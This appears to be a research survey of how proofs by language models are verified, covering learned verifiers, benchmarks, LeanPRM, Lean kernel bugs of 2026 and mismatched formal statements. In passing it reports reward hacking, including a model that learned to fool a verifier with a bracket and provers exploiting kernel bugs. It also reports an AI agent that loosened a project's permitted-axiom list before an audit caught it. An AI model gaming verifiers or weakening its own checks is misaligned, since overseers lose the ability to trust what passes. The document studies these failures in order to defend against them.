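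When solving a problem, M3 typically starts with 32 proofs and checks each four times. In each of up to ten rounds, it selects four promising proofs and writes both a local repair and a fresh rewrite of each. It stops early only when at least two proofs have passed every check, since a single perfect score may be a false acceptance. It then chooses the final answer through a knockout tournament. MiniMax reports that one of the largest gains came from instructing the verifier to separate what a proof states from what the verifier has filled in.

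The accompanying paper, *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the threshold for a human gold medal. These scores show that training with the new verifiers produced a strong model. But MiniMax gives no figure for M3 to compare with the rise from 2.9% to 8.0%. M3's verifiers were mainly the latest frontier models, so some of what MiniMax attributes to the layers of defence may be due to better judges.

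### Whether the defences last

A strict panel of verifiers can clearly lower false acceptance on a given set of proofs. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one with a reward modelled on DeepSeekMath-V2's and the other on example proofs and evaluations. They tested the original and both trained versions as verifiers on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models as the reference.

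| Verifiers | Judgments that must approve | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The strictest panel in the table rejected four out of five correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues accepted this because a rejected proof stays available for later rounds, while a false acceptance ends the search. Similarly, a prover can postpone a useful clause and still use it later. In training, however, a false rejection lowers the reward of a correct proof, so a panel that is too strict may discourage good arguments.

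Of the 25 proofs that the strictest panel accepted, the jury gave full marks to 23 and 6 out of 7 to one. A counterexample refutes the conclusion of the remaining proof. All 16 judgments had approved that proof, as had eight more from the original model. More judges of the same kind would probably not have caught the error.

The jury also overrates some proofs. At the 2026 IMO, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, while its own verifiers and the jury had both estimated about 32. Both had overrated the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. The true false-acceptance rate may therefore be higher than the 1.1% in the table. However, the jury had unanimously accepted proofs of only four of the contest problems, and all four received full marks.

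These tests used fixed collections of proofs, which cannot adapt to a verifier's weaknesses. So did *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), in which a verifier trained with a meta-verification reward beat GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. Iyengar advises remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes. For proofs in ordinary language, experts would have to grade proofs the verifier accepted at several points during training. Neither Shao and colleagues nor MiniMax reports doing this.

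Results from other tasks suggest that stronger verifiers slow exploitation but do not end it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two verifiers on medical and scientific questions. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92% of the time. With the weaker verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. The stronger verifier reduced this gap, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the improvements that the verifier newly credited.

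Retraining the verifier may also move its errors elsewhere. Mahdavi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a judge's results on proofs but did not make it more precise at accepting solutions with correct final answers. They take this as a sign that current models often reward style or procedure over validity. MiniMax's uniform format should remove some stylistic loopholes, and taking the lowest of the verifiers' scores should remove loopholes that work on only one of them. Training would still reward proofs with subtle errors that all the verifiers miss.

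The best evidence on correcting a verifier during training is Reddy and Karmakar's programming experiment. At the end of training, the frozen verifier overrated programs by 0.55 on average. Updating it with a language model's labels reduced this to 0.24, and updating it with real test results reduced it to 0.13. DeepSeekMath-V2's last two rounds resemble the language-model version because models supplied all the labels, though repeated checks probably made those labels more reliable than labels from a single check. The defences therefore probably lower false acceptance, but the remaining errors are likely to be ones that the verifiers share.

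Labels from outside the system could catch those errors, but they are expensive for proofs. Moshkov and colleagues trained on 2,048 proofs per update. To check 10% of them, the share that Reddy and Karmakar tested, experts would have to grade about 200 olympiad proofs per update, unless the model writes formal proofs that a kernel can check.

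## Benchmarks of learned verifiers against expert and formal grading

Experts cannot grade hundreds of proofs at every training update, but they can grade a collection once, and developers can then use it to test any number of verifiers. On such benchmarks, a model that agrees with the experts on almost 90% of proofs can still accept many of the incorrect proofs, and different models often accept the same ones.

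### How experts label a benchmark

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selection rounds, graded the proofs as correct or incorrect and gave a reason for each verdict. To test a verifier, researchers run it on 292 of these proofs, 36% of them correct, and compare its verdicts with the judges' to measure how often it accepts incorrect proofs and rejects correct ones.

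Expert labels contain errors too. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives a p of about 5%. Even a perfect verifier would therefore match only about 95% of the labels. GPT-5 matched 89.3% with one verdict per proof and 90.8% with a majority of five, about as often as one judge matches another. The corpus can hardly rank verifiers better than that, and it cannot confirm a false-acceptance rate of 1%.

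Labels based on final answers would be easier to collect but much less accurate. When o3 reached the right answer to a contest problem, its proof was correct only 59.5% of the time.

The corpus also shows that three of the four models compared, all except Qwen3-235B, were least accurate when grading their own proofs. For example, o3 correctly graded 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by three other models.

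### What one accuracy figure can hide

IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems, with expert grades from 0 to 7. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three inexpensive models on it, giving each a correct reference solution. Proofs passed if their expert grade was 6 or 7, and 34% did. The error rates below follow from Grayzel's reported precision and recall.

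| Verifier | Agreement with experts | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 65.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 16% | 9% |
| All three must accept | 87.9% | 7% | 22% |

A verifier that rejected every proof would be useless, but it would still agree with the experts two-thirds of the time. The majority and unanimous voting rules differ by less than two percentage points in agreement with the experts, but the majority rule accepts 107 wrong proofs and the unanimous rule accepts 45. Even under the unanimous rule, about one in seven accepted proofs is wrong. If only 1% of the proofs were correct and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten accepted proofs would be wrong.

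In an extreme case, Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all written by a weaker model and all wrong. GPT-5 rejected 41, for an accuracy of 85%, but all seven proofs it accepted were wrong. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority of five verdicts did not stop it from accepting wrong proofs.

### Labels from models that agree

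In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models do most of the labelling. The researchers varied the source of the problems, the model that wrote the proofs and the instructions it followed. In one method, they removed key steps from a correct proof and had a model fill them in, which tends to produce errors that are hard to notice. Three models then gave five verdicts between them on each proof, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five agreed.

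People checked samples from 30 combinations of source, model and instructions. Yang and colleagues discarded 12 because the people disagreed with the models too often. In the other 18, people and models agreed on 94.3% of the sampled proofs on average. The final training set has 20,904 examples and took less than 100 hours of human checking, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand. A flawed proof can still be labelled correct in the training data if all three models miss the error and the proof is not in the samples people checked.

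The test set has 141 correct and 97 incorrect proofs, each labelled by two people. Training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter verifier from 71.6% to 76.8%. The results for incorrect proofs imply that it accepted about 56% of them before training and 43% after, while it accepted about 90% of correct proofs both before and after. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from rejecting more incorrect proofs. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, reached 82.4% accuracy.

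Training can raise a verifier's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a verifier on their own corpus, which raised its accuracy on their test from 70.7% to 83.8%. When Yang and colleagues ran this verifier on their test set, it scored 64.6%, seven points below the model it was trained from.

### Shortcuts, prompts and style

A verifier can do well on a benchmark by using patterns that have little to do with validity. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for the Open Proof Corpus that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts the rest only if they contain a line of three hyphens. Language models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. The rule scored 65%, more than GPT-4.1 but only one point above rejecting every proof. A small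 classifier given only a numerical summary of each text scored 75%, so the labels are partly predictable without checking the steps.

Mahdavi and colleagues therefore added a second test of solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions to each problem reach the right answer, so a verifier can't infer the label from the topic or the author's usual skill. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with three different prompts on this test and on 204 contest proofs, few of which are correct. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on the Open Proof Corpus. Each verdict below is the majority of five judgments.

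| Prompt | Contest proofs: accepted ones that are correct | Contest proofs: correct ones accepted | Numerical problems: accepted ones with the right answer | Numerical problems: right ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18% | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 23% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Olympiad agent | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |
| Open Proof Corpus, after training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
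| Olympiad agent, after training | 50% | 96% | 66% | 23% |

Before training, changing only the wording of the prompt could triple the share of accepted contest proofs that were correct. Training more than doubled this share with the Open Proof Corpus prompt and largely removed the difference between the two specialised prompts.

On the numerical problems, the same training raised the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. Accepting solutions at random would give 50%. With this prompt, the verifier's acceptance rate fell from 67% to 17% for right solutions and from about 44% to about 10% for wrong ones. It became stricter with both kinds but hardly better at telling them apart.

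Mahdavi and colleagues think training mainly taught the model to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications. The numbers are consistent with that view, but also with a model that tries to check the mathematics when these 19 problems are too hard for it. Some of the newly rejected solutions may deserve rejection, since bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. But accepting a solution with a wrong answer is always a false acceptance, and more than a third of the accepted solutions had wrong answers.

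### LeanPRM

Lean can replace the experts if each sentence of an ordinary proof comes with a formal counterpart. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, published in October, had language models write the two side by side:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered sentences, each with Lean code for the same step. It sees no feedback from Lean, so it cannot go back and repair its mistakes.
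2. Lean compiles the code. If this fails, the error message points to a particular step.
3. A second model call reads the result. If the code compiled, it checks that the sentences match the code. If not, it decides whether the fault is in the mathematics or only in the code, and it may try once to repair the code without changing the mathematics.
4. In a proof that compiles, every step counts as correct. Otherwise the steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failed step and all later ones as incorrect.

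One theorem in the collection states that, for an exponent k of at least 2 and any bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. A failed attempt, shortened here, received these labels.

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix a bound N. | correct |
| 2. Try n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. | correct |
| 3. It remains to show that 1 is above N and that 1 divides the sum. | correct |
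| 4. Show directly that 1 is above N. | incorrect |
| 5. The sum is 1, and 1 divides 1. | incorrect |

Step 2 counts as correct because it is a legal move, even though the proof cannot succeed after it. By step 5 the proof has already failed, so that step counts as incorrect even though it is true.

The collection has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and no human labels. The labels for correct proofs seem more reliable than those for errors. In a blind audit of an early version, Claude Opus 5 disputed the label on 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. One of those 20 correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, and Lean rejected the step only because the code gave the library theorem in a form it did not accept.

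Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed every proof whose first failure belonged to a class that mostly reflected faults in the code. The remaining labels are still noisy. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, the auditor judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The auditor is a language model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may also overlook some of their errors.

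To test how useful these labels are, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B in the same way, one on LeanPRM and the other on PRM800K, the collection of human step labels. They tested both on LeanPRM-Bench, a held-out set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs, and on four outside benchmarks. On LeanPRM-Bench, a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

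| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
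| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

The Lean-based labels gave better results than the human ones on four of the five benchmarks. The exception, ProcessBench, has short solutions like those in PRM800K, and it counts a missing justification as an error only if the omission makes the solution invalid. The 9.4-point gain on IMO-GradingBench is the most convincing, because experts graded the proofs, which did not come from LeanPRM's own procedure.

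This comparison doesn't prove that Lean's labels are better than human ones. Part of the gain may come from the kind of text, because LeanPRM consists of full proofs and PRM800K of solutions with short answers. Training a third copy of the model on the same proofs with labels from a language model would have helped to separate the two effects, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not do this.

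The gain was also small when the verifier had to choose a proof. When it picked one of 16 attempts at an IMO-GradingBench problem, the pick was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The verifier trained on PRM800K picked a correct proof 33.2% of the time. Only 30% of all proofs were fully correct, but it accepted about 79%.

### The newest scores

The results for the four commercial models in the table are among the most recent on expert-graded proofs. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on IMO-GradingBench, at 85.4%, so the average of its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates was about 15%. These four models had no reference solution, unlike the models in Grayzel's test.

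The newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra appear on the leaderboard of Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which measures how well systems write formally verified proofs, not how well they judge informal ones. Four systems had a perfect score on October 29, 2026. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues had found that formal proving was far behind informal proving. The best formal model in their comparison solved under 19% of PutnamBench, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct informal proofs for 83% of a sample. The new scores suggest that this gap has closed or nearly closed on problems of this kind.

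Awarding partial credit is still difficult. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level and large differences in grade count more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76 on 48 flawed olympiad solutions. None of the 14 models tested reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Some models graded far too high. Even with the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5's grades were on average about two points too high out of seven.

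### Shared mistakes and panels of verifiers

All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. If they had erred independently at their average rates, the expected number of proofs mislabelled by all four would be less than one.

But not all of these 26 shared false acceptances involve an invalid step. One proof has 19 valid steps and then stops before producing the two numbers that the theorem requires. LeanPRM labels the last step of an unfinished proof incorrect, and all four models accepted that step.

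Another proof concerns 1,985 numbers that have no prime factor above 23. Lean rejected step 5, which claims that one can keep removing pairs whose product is a square until at most 512 numbers remain. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6. The benchmark counts all four as wrong, but the claim in step 5 is true as written in English. The flaw appears in step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Two pairs can have the same product, as 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 do, so the models that objected at step 6 were arguably more accurate than the benchmark's label.

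Grayzel's results give cleaner evidence of shared false acceptances because experts graded whole proofs. If the models' errors were independent, all three models would have accepted about 3 of the 659 wrong proofs, but they accepted 45. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 63 wrong proofs, so requiring the other two models to agree removed fewer than a third of its false acceptances. Mistakes in the experts' grades may account for some of the 45.

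Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses, a task that is mostly not about proofs. They estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two different prompts each, had an r of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, with an average of 92%, but their r was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. At that correlation, two judges that each err on 8% of cases both err on about 5%, compared with 0.6% if they were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges carried about as much information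 as two and that the best one beat the panel.

A panel with more independent judges is not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

A verifier with different training may catch some shared errors. A small verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained for longer, partly on LeanPRM, correctly labelled 8 of the 26 proofs that the commercial models all mislabelled. It also mislabelled 12 of the 128 that they all labelled correctly. Familiarity with the benchmark's conventions may explain some of the 8 correct labels.

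Shared errors also make benchmarks without expert labels harder to trust. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses a majority of three model verdicts to count how many of 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science a system can solve. When a different model judged the same proofs, the published totals changed by at most six, for instance from 94 to 93 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The totals are stable, but they would also be stable if both sets of verifiers accepted the same wrong proofs.

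### Errors that a fixed set does not contain

Existing benchmarks are too small to confirm the very low false-acceptance rates that hard problems require. In the earlier example, where 1% of submitted proofs are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those, it must accept fewer than about 1 in 11,000 wrong proofs for 99% of accepted proofs to be correct. To show this with 95% confidence, the verifier would have to reject about 33,000 wrong proofs without an error. Rejecting all 659 wrong proofs in IMO-GradingBench would only show that its false-acceptance rate is probably below 0.5%. Expert labels are even scarcer for research mathematics. Nature reported that in a 2026 round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems, specialists graded four systems' answers to ten problems.

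A larger test set would not solve the problem if the generator changes. One verifier did well on a fixed test whose answers came from models that had not trained against it, but a model later learned to fool it with a single bracket.

Researchers can plant errors in correct proofs to test a verifier on chosen weaknesses, including ones that are rare in ordinary model output. Ospanov and colleagues made their 48 test solutions this way, adding subtle faults, such as a lemma applied without justification, and matching each to a deduction in the marking scheme. But annotators can plant only the faults they think of, and a model in training can find others that its verifier misses.

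The incorrect proofs in LeanPRM are failed attempts by Claude models, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that these attempts may cover too narrow a range of errors. They suggest using their verifiers as reward models for training provers, but have not yet tested this.

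## Case reports and audits of formal checking

Formal checking should prevent the false acceptances that experts found in learned verifiers, because a kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step. But in 2026, bugs in Lean's kernel let false results through, including a "disproof" of a famous conjecture, though Lean's developers fixed them quickly. A more common problem is a valid proof of the wrong statement, which even a perfect kernel would accept.

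### What the guarantee rests on

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement should follow from the axioms. This depends on the logic, the kernel's code and the surrounding software. The result is useful only if the statement also means what its author intended. The table shows how each of these could fail for the theorem that no fraction squared equals 2.

| What the check rests on | Example of a failure |
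|---|---|
| The logic | The axioms contradict each other, so the theorem and its negation both have proofs |
| The kernel's code | The kernel accepts a step that the logic forbids |
| The surrounding software | The editor shows a tick although the kernel never checked the proof |
| The statement | The formal version covers only fractions with a denominator below 1,000 |

Users can also add their own axioms. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, including a special one that stands for any gap left in the proof. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) warns that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

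The list of axioms does not show assumptions that are part of the theorem's statement. Suppose the proof of a theorem T needs a result P that nobody has proved. If the author adds P as an axiom, the list includes it. If the author instead proves "if P, then T", the list omits P, although T is still unproved.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes two incidents that occurred while AI agents were formalizing a theorem from quantum complexity theory. In one, the team had turned an unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis, which only other checks and mathematical review could catch. In the other, an agent loosened the project's list of permitted axioms, and an audit detected the change 14 minutes later.

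### From Edinburgh LCF to independent checkers

Proof assistants have long kept their trusted code small to limit the damage from programming errors. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, traces this design to Edinburgh LCF, announced in 1975. Its designers made "theorem" a data type in the programming language ML and allowed only the inference rules to create theorems, a restriction that ML enforces on users' programs. HOL Light protects its theorems in the same way.

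Edinburgh LCF did not have to store a proof once it had the theorem. Its 1979 manual calls this an important practical gain, because large proofs clogged the computer's memory. But no other program can recheck a discarded proof. Lean keeps a complete record of each proof, so anyone can recheck it with a second kernel.

A second kernel helps if its programmers did not make the same mistakes. A Lean presentation from June 2026 lists nanoda, nanobruijn and lean4lean in addition to the reference kernel. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, the developers know where to look for a bug. Writing another kernel can also expose a bug. Mario Carneiro found one in Lean's kernel in May 2025 while developing lean4lean, according to a history of such cases in the discussion that Rute started.

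Running a second kernel takes fairly little time. In the tests reported on the Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda checked Mathlib, Lean's main library, in 16 minutes. It rejected all 97 invalid test cases and accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones. These results are reassuring about known kinds of error, but they are weak evidence that nanoda is free of bugs nobody has thought to test for.

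### The Lean kernel bugs of July 2026

The first of the two July bugs could make the kernel accept any statement. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 announced the repair. Only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had simpler ways to make Lean accept bad proofs.

The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator needs a copy of the theorem written by someone the user trusts, and checks that the submitted proof establishes that theorem using only permitted axioms.

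The second bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives the timeline in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July 2026, three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour, and Lean's release note announced a corrected version the same day.

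The disproof had also passed nanoda, which did not have the same bug, by exploiting a second, unrelated one. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same Lean bug because its programmers had adapted the relevant part from the reference kernel. Kernels that share a design can therefore share mistakes, as language-model judges do.

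Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list 12 changes to strengthen the kernel and related code. Five of these fixed faults that could lead to false theorems, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible fault of this kind. Two of the five faults affected comparator. The release notes of 21 August 2026 report more faults, some of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models.

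The table shows how other checkers performed on four of the faults. A dash means the release notes and the postmortem give no result for that checker.

| Fault in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz bug, July | rejected by the current version, accepted by one a week old | affected |
| Caching bug, August | rejected two false proofs | – |
| Bug in recognising propositions, August | accepted a false proof | probably unaffected |
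| Memory fault, August | unaffected | – |

Independent kernels protect better against accidents than against deliberate attempts to prove something false. A proof that happens to trigger a rare bug in one kernel is unlikely to trigger an unrelated bug in another, but someone who knows of a bug in each can write a proof that exploits both. De Moura's conclusion that checking with a second kernel still works is reasonable, but users need current versions of both kernels.

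A prover trained to get its proofs accepted is closer to the deliberate case. Provers trained against Lean have already benefited from faults in it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to succeed only because of a bug in an older version of Lean.

### Whether the kernel should be smaller

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, used the Collatz case to question why Lean has so much in its kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he stresses that he is not gloating, since Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too. He objects to Lean's design. HOL Light's kernel contains little more than basic logic, from which users' tools build recursive functions and new kinds of data, whereas Lean's kernel handles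 both directly.

Lean's kernel can evaluate recursive functions, which makes it easier for proofs to include computations and executable programs. HOL Light must justify such calculations through many basic inferences. But every feature in the kernel adds code that has to be correct, and the Collatz bug was in the code that handles new kinds of data.

In his postmortem, de Moura calls the bug an error in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The organisation that develops Lean promised more testing and more independent checkers in response. These measures do not fully answer Paulson, because a second program has to implement the same complicated rules and may get them wrong too. A proof assistant could combine a smaller kernel, which would leave fewer places for bugs, with a second kernel, which can catch those that remain.

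### Faults outside the kernel

A kernel can be free of errors and still give wrong results if the software it depends on fails. According to the August release notes, old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, can produce wrong results in rare cases, so Lean now requires a newer version. Kernels that do not use GMP would catch these errors, so a second kernel helps most when it shares as little software as possible with the first.

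The screen can also show a proof as checked when Lean has not checked it. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with blue ticks beside it. The security company used GPT-5.6 to find the fault and emphasises that it was not a bug in the kernel's logic. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the next test release included a fix.

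Some Lean proofs use the optional command `native_decide`, which settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the result. These proofs depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The compiler is much larger than the kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that its bugs have led to proofs of contradictions. They recommend that benchmarks forbid or restrict the command.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

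Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example of a misleading statement. He redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". Lean's kernel correctly accepts the proof, because 1 × 0 is 0, but Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". A reader who sees only the theorem would have no reason to suspect that the plus sign has a different meaning.

Most mismatches are accidental. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem asks for a proof that an endless word made of the letters a and b contains a certain number of special patterns if its smallest period, N, is large enough. A word has period p if moving it p places leaves it unchanged. The word …ababab… has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on, so its smallest period is 2.

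The formal version expressed "smallest" by assuming that W, the word, has no period below N:

for every N′ < N, W does not have period N′.

In Lean, N′ can be any natural number, including 0. Moving a word zero places never changes it, so every word has period 0. The formal version also requires N to be greater than 2ⁿ, so 0 is always below N. The assumption therefore implies that W does not have period 0, which is false for every word.

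Such a theorem is vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other, so no word satisfies them and any conclusion follows. A prover can derive the required patterns in a couple of lines without reasoning about any word, and it could just as easily derive that no such patterns exist. Adding the condition 0 < N′ fixes the statement.

This mistake is easy to miss because the formula sounds right when read aloud. A mathematician who hears "no smaller number is a period" thinks only of positive numbers. In a common check called back-translation, a language model turns the formal statement back into English, and a model or person compares the result with the original. Here the two could match perfectly despite the mistake.

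*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that back-translation missed a similar error in a project to formalize a reference work on mathematical functions. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics, passed the check. A later review of the proof showed that the assumptions about these zeros contradicted each other.

The project then added an automatic vacuity check, which replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement Q and reruns the same proof. In the CombiBench example, Q would replace the conclusion about patterns, and a proof from the contradiction would still work. The check flags the theorem because an arbitrary Q can't be proved from consistent hypotheses. It can miss a vacuous theorem if the proof doesn't use the contradiction.

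A statement can also be meaningful but weaker than intended. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO concerns a triangle with sides a, b and c. It asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0,

and asks when the two sides are equal. The answer is that this happens exactly when the triangle is equilateral. The version in miniF2F, the widely used set of competition problems, asked only for the inequality. A prover could therefore get full credit for half of the problem. When Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, restored the missing part, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B no longer solved it.

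A vacuity check cannot detect the missing half, because the inequality is a real theorem with a valid proof. Someone has to compare it with the original problem. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a study of formal proofs about games, tested on a small scale which errors such checks catch, by planting errors in proofs and statements for three game models. Lean caught all 12 invalid proof certificates, and a separate audit caught all six vacuous statements. Neither caught any of the six statements that concerned the wrong goal or the wrong version of a model.

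Lean's conventions can also turn a true theorem into a false one. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, compares two sets:

- M contains the numbers a² + 1.
- N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5.

Here, a and b can be any positive whole number. With ordinary subtraction, M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains all of M. But in the formal version, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …} and no longer contains 2. The formal statement is therefore false and a prover should fail to prove it, but the benchmark counts that failure as an unsolved problem.

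### The ProofGate audit

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate* (2026), audited published proofs from some of the leading provers. They used four checks:

1. The axiom check lists every axiom on which a proof depends.
2. The command check looks for forbidden proof commands.
3. The counterexample check looks for evidence that the statement is false.
4. The alignment check scores how well the formal statement matches the problem in English.

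An audit examined 635 proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. None had a hidden gap or used an axiom beyond those Lean needs for its logic and for trusting its compiler. Under a stricter standard that disallows trusting the compiler, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs passed. The other 11 used `native_decide`, so their proofs also depend on the compiler, though the theorems may well be true.

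The alignment check flagged many more problems, rating 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's test set as mismatched. It uses a small language model to compare the meanings of two texts, so its verdicts on individual statements may be wrong. The overall rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found in another study, but the model and the experts might not flag the same statements.

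The audit found no proofs to examine for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2. The files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with a placeholder where each proof should be. The prover may still have solved the problems, but outsiders could not check its results from those files.

Another audit also found few problems with the proofs themselves. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran Lean's axiom check on every successful proof from three provers. It found no hidden gaps in the proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a smaller version of Kimina's prover.

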